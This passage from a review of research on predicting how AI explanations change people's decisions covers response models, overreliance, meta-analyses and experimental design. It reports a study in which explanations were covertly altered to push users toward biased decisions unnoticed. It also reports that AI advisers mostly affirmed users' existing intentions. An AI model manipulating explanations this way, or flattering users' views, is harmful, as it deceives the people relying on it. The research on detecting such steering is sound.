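# Predicting how an explanation will change a person's decision

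## The task: predicting what an explanation will do to a decision

AI systems that help people decide often show an explanation along with their answer, or in place of it. Predicting the effect of an explanation means estimating, before anyone sees it, how much it will change a person's choice. In an experiment from *Decoding AI's Nudge* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2024), for example, a person reads a patient profile with six entries: gender, age, history of heart disease, body mass index, HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) and blood glucose. An AI model has already judged whether the patient has diabetes. The person isn't shown that judgement, but sees highlights on the two entries that weighed most in it, and then answers yes or no to the same question. A predictor should be able to estimate how many more people will answer yes when HbA1c and glucose are highlighted than when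 nothing is, and how the answers will change when age and gender are highlighted instead.

Nearly every study of this kind has a case (here the patient), an AI output, an explanation, and a person who makes the final decision. The output is often a probability, which the system can turn into a recommendation, meaning the decision the AI proposes. An explanation is whatever the system shows the person as the reason for the output or as a guide to it. Li and colleagues found that most experiments give a recommendation straight away, give one only after the person has committed to a first answer, or give an explanation with no recommendation.

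One kind of explanation, a feature attribution, gives each input feature a score for how far it pushed the AI's output. Two methods of computing these scores are common in this literature. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of one case, runs the AI on each, and fits a simple model that matches the AI's outputs close to that case. The simple model's weights are the explanation. In a flu diagnosis, for example, sneezing and headache might count for flu and the absence of fatigue against it. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), divides the difference between the AI's average output and its output for this case among the features. Each feature's share is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the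 features could become known.

Other explanations don't use scores. A rule pairs a condition with an output ("if HbA1c is above 6.5%, diabetes"). Highlights mark the parts of the input that mattered most, and a text rationale gives reasons in sentences, which a language model now usually writes. The form of an explanation can affect decisions even when its content stays the same. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out, and showed them the same kind of feature scores as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or text. Only the chart and the text made people significantly more likely to switch from their first answer to the AI's.

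### The response model and the explanation effect

A response model gives the probability of each choice a person might make:

$$P(a \mid x, e, u)$$

Here $a$ is the choice, $x$ the case and $e$ the explanation, together with the recommendation if the screen shows one. The last term, $u$, is the user state, meaning anything true of the person at that moment that bears on the response, such as a first opinion, confidence, attention or trust. For example, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that when a student's first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. When there is no data on the person, the model omits $u$ and describes a population of readers.

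The explanation effect is a difference between two such probabilities:

$$P(a \mid x, e, u) - P(a \mid x, e_0, u)$$

The term $e_0$ stands for a specified alternative to the explanation. If 60% of a group would answer yes with the highlights and 45% without them, the effect on "yes" is 15 percentage points. This effect is causal, and researchers estimate it by comparing groups because no one can see the same case for the first time twice.

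*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines a related measure, the behavioral value of an explanation, as the average difference in how well people decide with and without it. If decisions are judged by accuracy, the behavioral value is the explanation effect on the correct choice, averaged over cases and people. Because opposite effects cancel in the average, an explanation that raises the chance of a correct choice by 20 percentage points on half the cases and lowers it by 20 on the other half has a behavioral value of zero, even though it changes many decisions.

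A proof in the same paper helps show why this task needs data about people. The system computes an explanation from the case and the AI's output, so the explanation adds no information to them. An ideal reasoner who saw both and knew how such cases tend to turn out would decide just as well without the explanation. If an explanation improves people's decisions, it must therefore be because they fall short of that reasoner, for example by overlooking an entry or giving it too little weight. Reading the explanation more closely will not reveal how large the improvement is.

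### The effect depends on the comparison

The size of an explanation's effect is defined only relative to a specified $e_0$. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some saw the label from an AI that was right 87% of the time, and some also saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the AI's model. Cohen and colleagues gave 27 students visual puzzles to solve first alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. In a separate experiment, they used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with 20 students in each condition.

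| Explanation | Alternative ($e_0$) | Measure | With explanation | With alternative | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label and heatmap, hotel reviews (Lai and Tan) | No help | Correct | 72.5% | 51.1% | +21.4 |
| Same | Label alone | Correct | 72.5% | 61.9% | +10.6 |
| Same | Label and random heatmap | Followed the AI | 78.7% | 73.4% | +5.3 |
| Answer and explanation, visual puzzles (Cohen and colleagues) | No help | Correct | 48.8% | 37.0% | +11.8 |
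| Same | Answer alone | Correct | 48.8% | 49.8% | −1.0 |
| Answer and language-model rationale, LSAT (Cohen and colleagues) | Answer alone | Correct | 72.5% | 48.5% | +24.0 |
| Same | Answer and expert's rationale | Correct | 72.5% | 55.5% | +17.0 |

About half of the heatmap's apparent 21-point gain in accuracy over no help comes from the label. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, adding the real heatmap to the label raised accuracy by 10 points, and adding a heatmap that shaded words at random raised it by 7, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. People did follow the AI significantly more often with the real heatmap, so its content had some effect, but much of the effect seems to come from having any heatmap at all.

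On the visual puzzles, the whole gain came from the AI's answer, and the explanation added only confidence. The LSAT result points strongly the other way. But the groups were small, and the two experiments differed in the AI model and the style of explanation as well as the task, so the contrast doesn't establish a general difference between visual and verbal tasks.

Sometimes the useful comparison is with a different explanation. In a news-labelling experiment, *The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports that people changed 19.89% of their decisions after a detailed explanation from a GPT model and 7.53% after a brief one. This helps someone choosing between the two, but it doesn't show how much either adds to the AI's label alone.

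### Three targets that papers mix

Researchers in this area predict three different things: the person's final decision, the change the explanation causes in that decision, and the person's guess of what the AI will output. The names used for these tasks do not always distinguish them.

Researchers call the task of guessing an AI's output forward simulation. In the diabetes case, participants would answer "what did the AI conclude?" instead of "does this patient have diabetes?" Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies and classified forward simulation as a measure of understanding the model, separate from how well people decide with the AI's help. The separation is right because a doctor may know exactly what the AI will conclude about a patient and still disagree with it. A 2020 study by Buçinca and others, cited by Spillner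 and colleagues, also supports the separation, since results on such stand-in tasks failed to predict results on the real decisions.

The final decision and the change in it are easier to confuse, because the same response model can supply both. The usual score for a response model is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what people actually did:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(a_i \mid x_i, e_i, u_i)$$

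Lower scores are better. The score is 0.11 if the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the score the most.

Now suppose that 90 out of 100 patients are clear-cut, and 95% of people give the obvious answer for them with or without highlights. The other 10 are borderline. For those, 30% of people answer yes without highlights and 70% with them, and half the people see highlights. If a model ignores the explanation, its best prediction for the borderline patients is a 50% chance of yes. It still predicts 90.5% of all decisions correctly, with a log loss of 0.248. A perfect model reaches 92.5% and 0.240. The scores are almost the same, even though the first model predicts that explanations have no effect and highlights raise the share of yes answers for borderline patients by 40 percentage points.

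Real data show much the same pattern. In the drop-out experiment, people recorded a first choice, then saw the AI's suggestion. They switched 0.68% of the time when the AI agreed with them and 42.9% of the time when it disagreed. If the AI disagreed on half the cases, a rule that predicts people will keep their first choice would be right about 78% of the time, even though it ignores the explanation. Yet in the analysis by Spillner and colleagues, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 for people with no experience of AI, compared with a suggestion alone. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 2 to 22, but even at the low end the explanation doubles the odds of switching, an effect the rule cannot capture.

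The remedy is to test the predicted change directly, as Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Volunteers judged whether a person or an AI had written a short text, aided by explanations that gave hints about what to look for. On texts not used to fit it, the response model had a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version without the hints, which is barely better than a coin toss. To test the predicted change, the researchers compared the predicted and observed differences in people's choices between pairs of explanations for the same text. The average error was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always predicting no difference.

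So the model's predictions contain some information about the effect, but less than its log loss suggests. Some of the error is noise, because only about four people judged each text with each explanation. If each person in two groups of four tossed a fair coin, the groups' shares of heads would differ by 0.27 on average, and no model could predict that difference.

### Following the AI when it is wrong

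A change in decisions can be good or bad. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. In the drop-out experiment, among people whose first choice the AI contradicted, 34% switched when the AI was wrong, and 52% kept their choice when it was right.

An explanation that only makes the AI more convincing reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. Suppose the AI is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes people follow it 10 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. They gain 7 correct decisions and lose 3, so accuracy rises along with overreliance. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, in which 320 people predicted incomes and exam results. Neutrally worded rationales made people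 follow the AI significantly more often than its prediction alone did, but accuracy did not change significantly. In an exploratory breakdown, reliance on wrong predictions rose by as much as reliance on right ones, and in places by more, which may explain why accuracy did not improve.

The trade does not always occur. In the LSAT experiment, language-model rationales raised agreement with correct AI answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong AI answers that students corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. A predictor has to give an explanation's effect separately for correct and wrong AI answers, because predicting only that people will agree more does not distinguish this result from the trade.

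### Who wants such predictions

Designers want these predictions because testing explanations on people is slow, and intuition about what will help is poor. Shu and colleagues began with hints written by three leading language models. Readers who used the hints were right 51.3% of the time, close to chance, and learning this took 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers over four months. Even an imprecise predictor would have been useful if it could have ruled out the worst hints beforehand.

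A system that adapts to its user needs to predict how an explanation will affect a particular kind of person. In the drop-out experiment, when the AI wrongly contradicted a correct first choice, 73.3% of people without experience of AI switched to its answer after reading a text explanation, compared with 36.9% of those with experience. These are descriptive figures from small subgroups, but if they hold up, the same explanation is much riskier for some readers than for others.

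Auditors worry instead that someone may shape explanations to steer people. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, showed that this is practical. They fitted response models for four tasks, including predictions of income and of reoffending, and used them to alter the feature scores on the screen while the AI's recommendations stayed the same. The altered scores could push people towards decisions biased by sex or race, and participants generally noticed nothing odd about them. Asking users whether an explanation misled them is therefore a weak check, and auditors need to estimate how the explanation affected their decisions. The response models predicted only 65% to 79% of decisions correctly, so steering people does not require a very accurate model.

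## Choosing what to measure about the explanation, the task and the person

A response model can use only recorded facts, so its builder must first decide which facts about the explanation, the task and the person to collect. An input that predicts the final decision well, such as the person's first opinion, may not help predict the explanation effect. To show that an input changes the explanation effect, an experiment has to compare people who saw the explanation with people who saw the alternative, and find that the difference between their decisions depends on the input. Many experiments on AI-assisted decisions do not make this comparison.

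Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) say in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a person's reliance on AI depends on how likely they think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Most inputs that have changed decisions in experiments seem to work by affecting how sure people are of the AI or of themselves.

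### Why an average near zero can hide large effects

The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 33 experiments and found that the average effect of explanations on accuracy was close to zero. In the experiments that compared an AI's answer plus an explanation with the answer alone, which involved 7,706 people, the explanation raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy scores on a task have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that is a gain of about 1.4 points. The gain was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant in experiments with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The answer and explanation together raised accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, so most of that gain probably comes from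 the answer.

It would be a mistake to conclude that explanations leave decisions alone, because the gains and losses from a persuasive explanation can cancel. Take a task with two options, where people make a first choice and then see the AI's answer. Suppose an explanation makes them more likely, by an amount $\delta$, to switch whenever the AI disagrees with them, whether or not the AI is right. The change in accuracy is

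$$\delta\,[P(\text{AI right, person wrong}) - P(\text{AI wrong, person right})] = \delta\,(q - p)$$

where $q$ is the AI's accuracy and $p$ is the accuracy of the first choices. In the drop-out experiment, Spillner and colleagues wanted a task at which people and the AI were both good but imperfect, and they weakened the AI to achieve this. First choices were right 65.5% of the time and the AI 73%. An explanation that raised switching by 30 percentage points would therefore have raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Experimenters have good reasons to match people and AI in this way, but doing so nearly guarantees a small average effect on accuracy for any explanation that merely persuades.

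Haag's figures on the variation between experiments fit this account. Removing five of the 68 estimates cut the share of variation that chance can't explain from 50% to 15%, so most of the experiments are consistent with a small average effect. But each estimate is already an average over many cases, so the meta-analysis can't detect effects that cancel out within an experiment.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) show the cancelling directly in *Arguments that Alter Minds*. They took 100 common-sense questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had the language model GPT-4o write an argument for and an argument against every answer. One question asks where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer is the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many households share bedrooms. Five people rated each answer with each argument on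 a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), giving 3,000 ratings. The table shows how these ratings changed relative to those of other people who saw no argument.

| Argument shown | Social questions, correct answer | Social questions, wrong answer | General questions, correct answer | General questions, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the answer | −0.26 | +0.47 | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer | −1.39 | −0.49 | −1.08 | −0.45 |
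| Both | −0.75 | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.17 |

An argument in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lowered those of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it sound doubtful, though they didn't test this. Averaged over all answers, the change was 0.1 on the social questions and 0.0 on the general ones, so a model given only the presence of an argument would predict almost no effect and be wrong about both kinds of answer.

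### The explanation

Arguments against an answer moved people more than arguments for it, partly because ratings of correct answers started above 4 and had little room to rise. But ratings of wrong answers started near 2.4, with much more room to rise than to fall, and arguments against these answers still lowered ratings about as much as arguments for them raised ratings. iStart's trade-press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a similar pattern in an experiment on screening ideas. Evaluators who read narrative explanations became especially likely to follow the AI's advice to reject an idea, even when that advice was wrong. So a predictor should record which way an explanation pushes as well as how strongly.

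Whether the explanation supports a right or a wrong answer also matters, but this is harder to use in a prediction because no one knows at the time whether the answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an AI answer, and half of the answers were right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each right judgement. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw something different with the answer.

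| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Explanation rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are right. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. The summary improved both rates, though by less than the two-sided explanation, which they describe as the only one to improve both. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of at least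 13 points, and the rise in acceptance of right answers is the only change that can be distinguished from noise.

The two-sided explanation seems to have helped these participants tell right answers from wrong ones, but showing both arguments had the opposite effect in the common-sense experiment. Scores for correct answers fell considerably while scores for wrong answers hardly changed, which narrowed the gap between them on the social questions from 1.8 points to 1.0. The most likely reason is what people already knew. Nearly everyone can answer a common-sense question, so a case against the correct answer only adds doubt. Palod and colleagues recruited people who mostly couldn't solve the problems and had more to gain from hearing both sides.

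Length has been a weaker predictor. Palta and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of words in an argument and how much it changed ratings, although one model wrote all the arguments from the same instructions, so their lengths may not have varied much. In the news-labelling experiment, detailed explanations changed more decisions than brief ones, but they also contained more reasons. The effects of length and number of reasons are therefore hard to separate, and the number of reasons may be the better input.

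The tone of an explanation significantly affected people's ratings in one of the three settings tested in *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025). The study had 292 people rate how much they wanted to see invented films, 338 rate their agreement with positions on topics such as school uniforms, and 215 rate how likely defendants were to reoffend. Each person rated the same items three times, first without an explanation, then with a neutrally worded one, and then with one in an assigned tone, which was neutral again for a control group. Tone had a significant overall effect on opinions (p = 0.002), where the humorous version differed from the neutral, formal and authoritative ones, but no significant effect on interest in films (p = 0.18) or on risk scores (p = 0.95).

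An AI's stated confidence has a much larger effect on the final decision. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to decide on eight loan applications each. The odds of agreeing with the AI were 3.4 times as high when its stated confidence was high as when it was low. Someone who agreed 60% of the time at low confidence would agree about 84% of the time at high confidence. The confidence figures came from the AI model, so people might have agreed more often on the high-confidence loans anyway. Confidence did not significantly change the effect of the explanations. It belongs in a response model as a predictor of the final decision, but there is no evidence so far that it helps predict the explanation effect.

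Cau and Spano compared styles of explanation in the same experiment. Feature attributions did not significantly improve accuracy at their threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.035). Haag likewise found no significant difference between attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals, which describe how a case would have to change for the AI's output to change. In an exploratory analysis of the loan data, counterfactuals raised accuracy, and the coefficients suggest that almost all of the gain came on cases where the AI was wrong. A label for the type of explanation is easy to record but looks like a poor summary of what the explanation contains.

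The evidence an explanation cites may matter more, though the study that suggests this measured trust rather than decisions. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 people AI answers with explanations that differed in reasoning, evidence, style and layout. Citations and statistics raised trust in nearly every subject, and people generally trusted a neutral style more than an emotional or flattering one. Visual emphasis made little difference except in mathematics and logic. Explanations written openly to persuade can do worse than plain ones. In an exploratory count by Marusich and colleagues, 30% of people who saw only the AI's predictions ended up more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral rationales and lower with persuasive ones.

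### The task

People's accuracy without help, $p$, is one of the most useful things to measure because of the formula $\delta(q - p)$. An explanation that simply persuades will raise people's accuracy if the AI is more accurate than they are and lower it if the AI is less accurate. Designers can estimate $p$ before writing any explanation by having a separate group work through the cases alone, which also measures how difficult each case is.

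In an experiment by Fan and colleagues, people noticed wrong answers better when the questions were easy. On easy questions, average trust was 4.98 for right answers and 3.69 for wrong answers with misleading explanations, on a scale up to 7. On hard questions, people trusted the wrong answers slightly more than the right ones. The analysis treated each person's responses as independent, which overstates the precision. This gives reason to doubt the small reversal on hard questions, though the gap on easy ones is large.

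People also need some way to check what an explanation claims. In mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps, trust fell from 4.98 to 3.95 when the answer was wrong. In biology and medicine, where a reader mostly has to take facts on authority, trust rose from 4.76 to 5.10 when the answer was wrong. These fields differ in many other ways, so this is indirect evidence. A 2025 experiment by Kim and others, cited by Palod and colleagues, provides more direct evidence. Explanations from a language model increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when sources were provided or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. A designer could record whether an explanation contains a claim that the reader can verify from the screen, which is more specific than recording the field.

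Another property of the task that experiments seldom vary is whether people learn how their earlier decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies and found that explanations were associated with better joint performance only when participants received feedback on outcomes. Only ten of the studies gave feedback, and they used different tasks from the rest, so something other than feedback may explain the difference. Whether people get feedback is still worth recording, because those who do can learn which explanations suggest the AI is wrong.

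### The person

Whether an explanation can change a person's decision depends on their first opinion. In the drop-out experiment, people almost never switched when the AI agreed with them, so nearly all of the explanation's effect must come from cases where they disagreed. How people reached their first opinion also matters. Spillner and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the time spent on the first choice cut the odds of switching by 18%.

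Palta and colleagues also report that initial ratings anchor later ones. For each extra point an answer scored without an argument, the change in its rating after an argument was about half a point lower. This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it appears, because different people gave the ratings before and after. The result describes how plausible an answer looks to people in general and can't show that individuals held on to their own views. Chance would also produce some of the effect, because an answer that happened to get high ratings from its first five raters would tend to get lower ones from the next five.

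Confidence strongly predicted whether people switched in the visual puzzles of Cohen and colleagues, but that result concerns the final decision. It doesn't establish whether an explanation adds more for unsure people than for sure ones, which probably depends on whether the unsure people have good reason to be unsure.

The closest measure of that is familiarity with the particular problem. Palod and colleagues asked participants before each problem whether they knew the answer, might solve it given time, or couldn't solve it. On problems they said they knew, participants judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% with arguments for and against it. On problems they might have solved, the figures were 47.4% and 64.0%. These subgroups are small, but the change in the effect's sign is what one would expect from the contrast with the common-sense questions.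 It seems better to ask people about the particular problem than about their general expertise, because self-rated knowledge of the subject had no significant effect on switching in the drop-out experiment.

Measuring personality has so far not helped predict an explanation's effect. Okoso and colleagues measured five standard personality traits and found no significant correlation with the effect of tone in any of their three experiments. Cau and Spano tested need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, and found no significant difference in accuracy between low and high scorers (p = 0.78). But everyone in that test saw explanations, so it leaves open whether the trait changes how much explanations help.

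Results for age are mixed. In the film experiment, older participants responded better to a formal tone (a correlation of about 0.3) and worse to a romantic one (about −0.3), but age was not significantly related to how tone affected opinions or risk scores. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, when the answer was wrong, trust fell by 0.14 points among people aged 18 to 24 and by 1.07 among those over 65, though the older group was small. Trust also fell less among people without a degree than among graduates.

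Sample size is part of the problem. Suppose an experiment has just enough participants to detect an explanation effect of a certain size. Splitting the sample into two equal groups doubles the variance of each group's estimated effect, and the difference between the two estimates has four times the original variance. Detecting a difference between the groups as large as the original effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many. Few experiments with two or three hundred participants can settle whether a trait changes the explanation effect, so most null results for traits are weak evidence that the trait makes no difference.

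An explanation's content can't affect someone who doesn't read it. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation, and 87% of the people shown it didn't comply. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the screen with the AI's suggestion. People who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer, so they were not simply careless. The 87% is probably higher than the share who would skip an explanation when the AI disagrees with them, which is when reading it matters most. The hidden instruction came on the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them as when it didn't.

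In their tone experiments, Okoso and colleagues also hid an instruction in an explanation and excluded participants who missed it. This makes sense for studying how tone affects people who read the explanation, but if many real users skip the text, the average effect across all users will be smaller.

Reading time is a risky input because the explanation itself changes it. Compared with no explanation, highlights made people spend 1.9 times as long on their final decision, charts 3.2 times and text 4.0 times, and the formats rank in the same order by how much they led people to switch. A model that holds reading time constant may therefore remove part of the effect it is supposed to measure. Reading time is also unknown in advance. A designer who needs a prediction beforehand can use the format, whether the AI is likely to disagree with the person, and how often similar people have read similar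 explanations.

### Ratings of explanations are a poor substitute for decisions

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier than finding out how it changed their decisions. For example, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six styles of explanation by having people rate them in written scenarios, such as a bank refusing a loan to a retired woman. Such ratings can show which explanations people like or understand, but the participants had no decision to make, so the data can't be used to fit a response model. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behavior.

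People can rate one source of advice as much more convincing than another without making significantly different decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with no one. The final sample was 572 people, including those who gave the advice. People rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human advice by 0.91 standard deviations, and the AI as more trustworthy by 0.92. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, with no significant differences.

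Among people who received advice, the initial plan accounted for about 69% of the variation in final donations that was not explained by the type of adviser. In the chat records, 87% of the AI advisers affirmed what the person already intended, compared with 47% of the human advisers, which may explain why the ratings were so high. Advice that agrees with someone may well seem convincing without giving them a reason to change.

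AI advice could still have lowered donations by a fair amount in the experiment, since the interval around the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from roughly £10 less to £1 more. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI and the humans suggested nearly the same one, about £36, so there was little reason to expect different donations from the two groups. But the experiment does rule out using the ratings as a stand-in for the decision. A predictor trained on how convincing people found the advice would have forecast a large difference in donations between AI and human advice, and the researchers found none.

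Helpfulness ratings have a similar problem in the exam experiment. Participants rated the full reasoning trace helpful less often than any other explanation, although their accuracy with it tied for the highest. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% when they found the trace unhelpful. With two-sided explanations, they were more accurate when they found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%). A helpfulness rating would need a different interpretation for each kind of explanation, and working that out would require data on people's decisions anyway.

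The table grades each input by the evidence that it changes the explanation effect, and notes where an input mainly predicts the final decision.

| Input | Strength of evidence | Known before the explanation is shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer the explanation supports or attacks | Strong for judgements of plausibility | Yes |
| Whether the AI's answer is right | Moderate; the size varies between experiments | No, only as a probability |
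| Format, such as text or highlights | Moderate; one experiment with wide intervals | Yes |
| Length | Weak and mixed | Yes |
| Tone | Weak; affected opinions but not film or risk ratings | Yes |
| Citations and statistics | Weak; trust ratings only | Yes |
| The AI's stated confidence | Strong for the final decision; no sign that it changes the explanation effect | Yes |
| People's accuracy without help, compared with the AI's | Strong for effects on accuracy, by arithmetic | Yes, if a separate group tries the cases |
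| Difficulty | Moderate; trust ratings only | Yes, from the same group |
| Whether the reader can check the explanation | Weak; mostly indirect | Yes, by inspecting it |
| Feedback on earlier decisions | Weak; ten studies with different tasks | Yes |
| First opinion, and whether the AI disagrees with it | Strong | Only if the person records it first |
| Confidence in the first opinion | Strong for the final decision; little evidence on the explanation effect | Only if someone asks |
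| Familiarity with the case | Suggestive; small subgroups | Only if someone asks |
| Experience of AI | Suggestive; one exploratory result | Yes, from a questionnaire |
| Personality and need for cognition | None found, in tests too small or not designed to rule it out | Yes, from a questionnaire |
| Age and education | Weak and inconsistent | Yes, from a questionnaire |
| Whether the person reads the explanation | Strong in principle; experiments rarely measure it | No |

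## Collecting decisions and setting a fair test

A person can judge a given patient for the first time only once, so experiments can only compare groups of people. How much we can learn from the comparison depends on how the experimenter decided what each person saw.

### Randomising the explanation within each case

In the simplest sound design, several people judge each case and are randomly assigned to see either the explanation or the alternative. Li and colleagues came close to this with their diabetes task. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, including one without AI help and one with highlights alone, and everyone judged 30 patients drawn at random from the same pool of 500. After exclusions, 53 people remained in the condition without help and 46 in the one with highlights. Each of these two conditions therefore had about three decisions per patient, which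 is enough to estimate the average effect of the highlights but far too few to estimate the effect for a single patient.

The conditions also need to run at the same time and with the same AI. In the drop-out experiment, Spillner and colleagues first tested highlights and no explanation, using AI suggestions fixed in advance, then tested text and charts in a second round, using suggestions from a fitted model. The AI was about equally accurate in both rounds, but it may have been wrong about different students. Some of the large advantage of text and charts over no explanation could come from the change of AI or participants.

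An experiment without a no-explanation condition can only compare explanations with each other. Shu and colleagues had no such condition when they collected the decisions for their response model. Every volunteer saw one of two sets of hints with each text, and the website served whichever pairing of text and hints had the fewest decisions so far. This kept the numbers even and let the researchers compare the two sets, but they couldn't measure what either set added to the text. They included a text-only condition in a later randomised experiment. People were right 50.2% of the time with the text alone and 51.3% with the original hints, so those hints had probably done almost nothing for accuracy.

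Experimenters can easily change more than the explanation by accident. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which 552 US adults practised checking health claims. Some used an AI that gave its answer first, and others used one that gave the evidence first. About eight days later, the evidence-first group judged new claims no better than the answer-first group, and possibly slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). But the groups also differed in whether people committed to an answer, whether they could revise it and what feedback they got, so the result can't be attributed to the order.

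For each decision, the experimenter should record the case, the AI's output, the exact explanation, the probability of showing it, and whatever was known about the person at that moment. Anything measured later could be affected by the explanation. Li and colleagues gave their test of thinking style after the decisions about the 30 patients. This kept the test from influencing the decisions but left a small chance that working with the AI influenced the scores.

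Attention checks raise a similar problem. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted before they could make their final decision. A check like this makes people read the explanation, which many real users won't do.

### Showing both versions to the same person

People differ a lot, so it is tempting to compare each person with themselves. The danger is carryover, meaning that what someone sees first affects how they respond later. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, work out what happens when half the participants get version A and then version B, the other half get them in the reverse order, and the analyst pools all the answers. The pooled estimate is

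$$\tau + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

where $\tau$ is the true average effect. The term $\delta$ is the average carryover among people who saw the alternative first, minus the average carryover among people who saw the explanation first. Pooling is safe if the two kinds of carryover are equal, even if neither is zero.

The two carryover effects will rarely be equal when the explanation is of a single case. Suppose highlights raise the share of yes answers by 10 percentage points, and people remember them perfectly. People who see the highlights first still answer yes 10 points more often when the highlights disappear, while people who start without highlights carry nothing over. Then $\delta$ is −10, and the pooled estimate is 5 points, half the true effect.

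Using different cases reduces carryover but may not remove it, because someone who learns from highlights that HbA1c matters can use that knowledge on the next patient. Researchers often test for carryover and pool the data if they don't find any. Liu and Zhang show that this test generally has less power than the test for the effect, and that confidence intervals after pooling are typically too narrow. They recommend using knowledge of the subject to argue that the carryover is equal, then reporting how unequal it would have to be to overturn the conclusion. The first answers alone always give a valid randomised comparison.

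Medical researchers sometimes leave a gap between unaided and AI-assisted diagnoses so that clinicians are less likely to remember individual cases. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 images alone, then diagnosed them again three months later, in a shuffled order and with AI predictions. But because everyone worked without the AI first, any improvement could also come from three more months of experience, which matters most for the junior doctors.

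### How many people changed their answer

Suppose 50% of one random group choose yes without an explanation, and 60% of another choose yes with one. The explanation effect on "yes" is 10 percentage points. The explanation may have changed the answers of more than 10% of people, because any who moved from yes to no would offset some who moved from no to yes.

Let $s$ be the share of people who would say yes only with the explanation, and $d$ the share who would say yes only without it. Everyone else would give the same answer either way. The experiment shows that $s - d = 10\%$. If nobody moved to no, $s$ is 10%. At the other extreme, everyone who would have said no without the explanation switches to yes, so $s$ is 50% and $d$ is 40%. In general, if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares choosing yes without and with the explanation,

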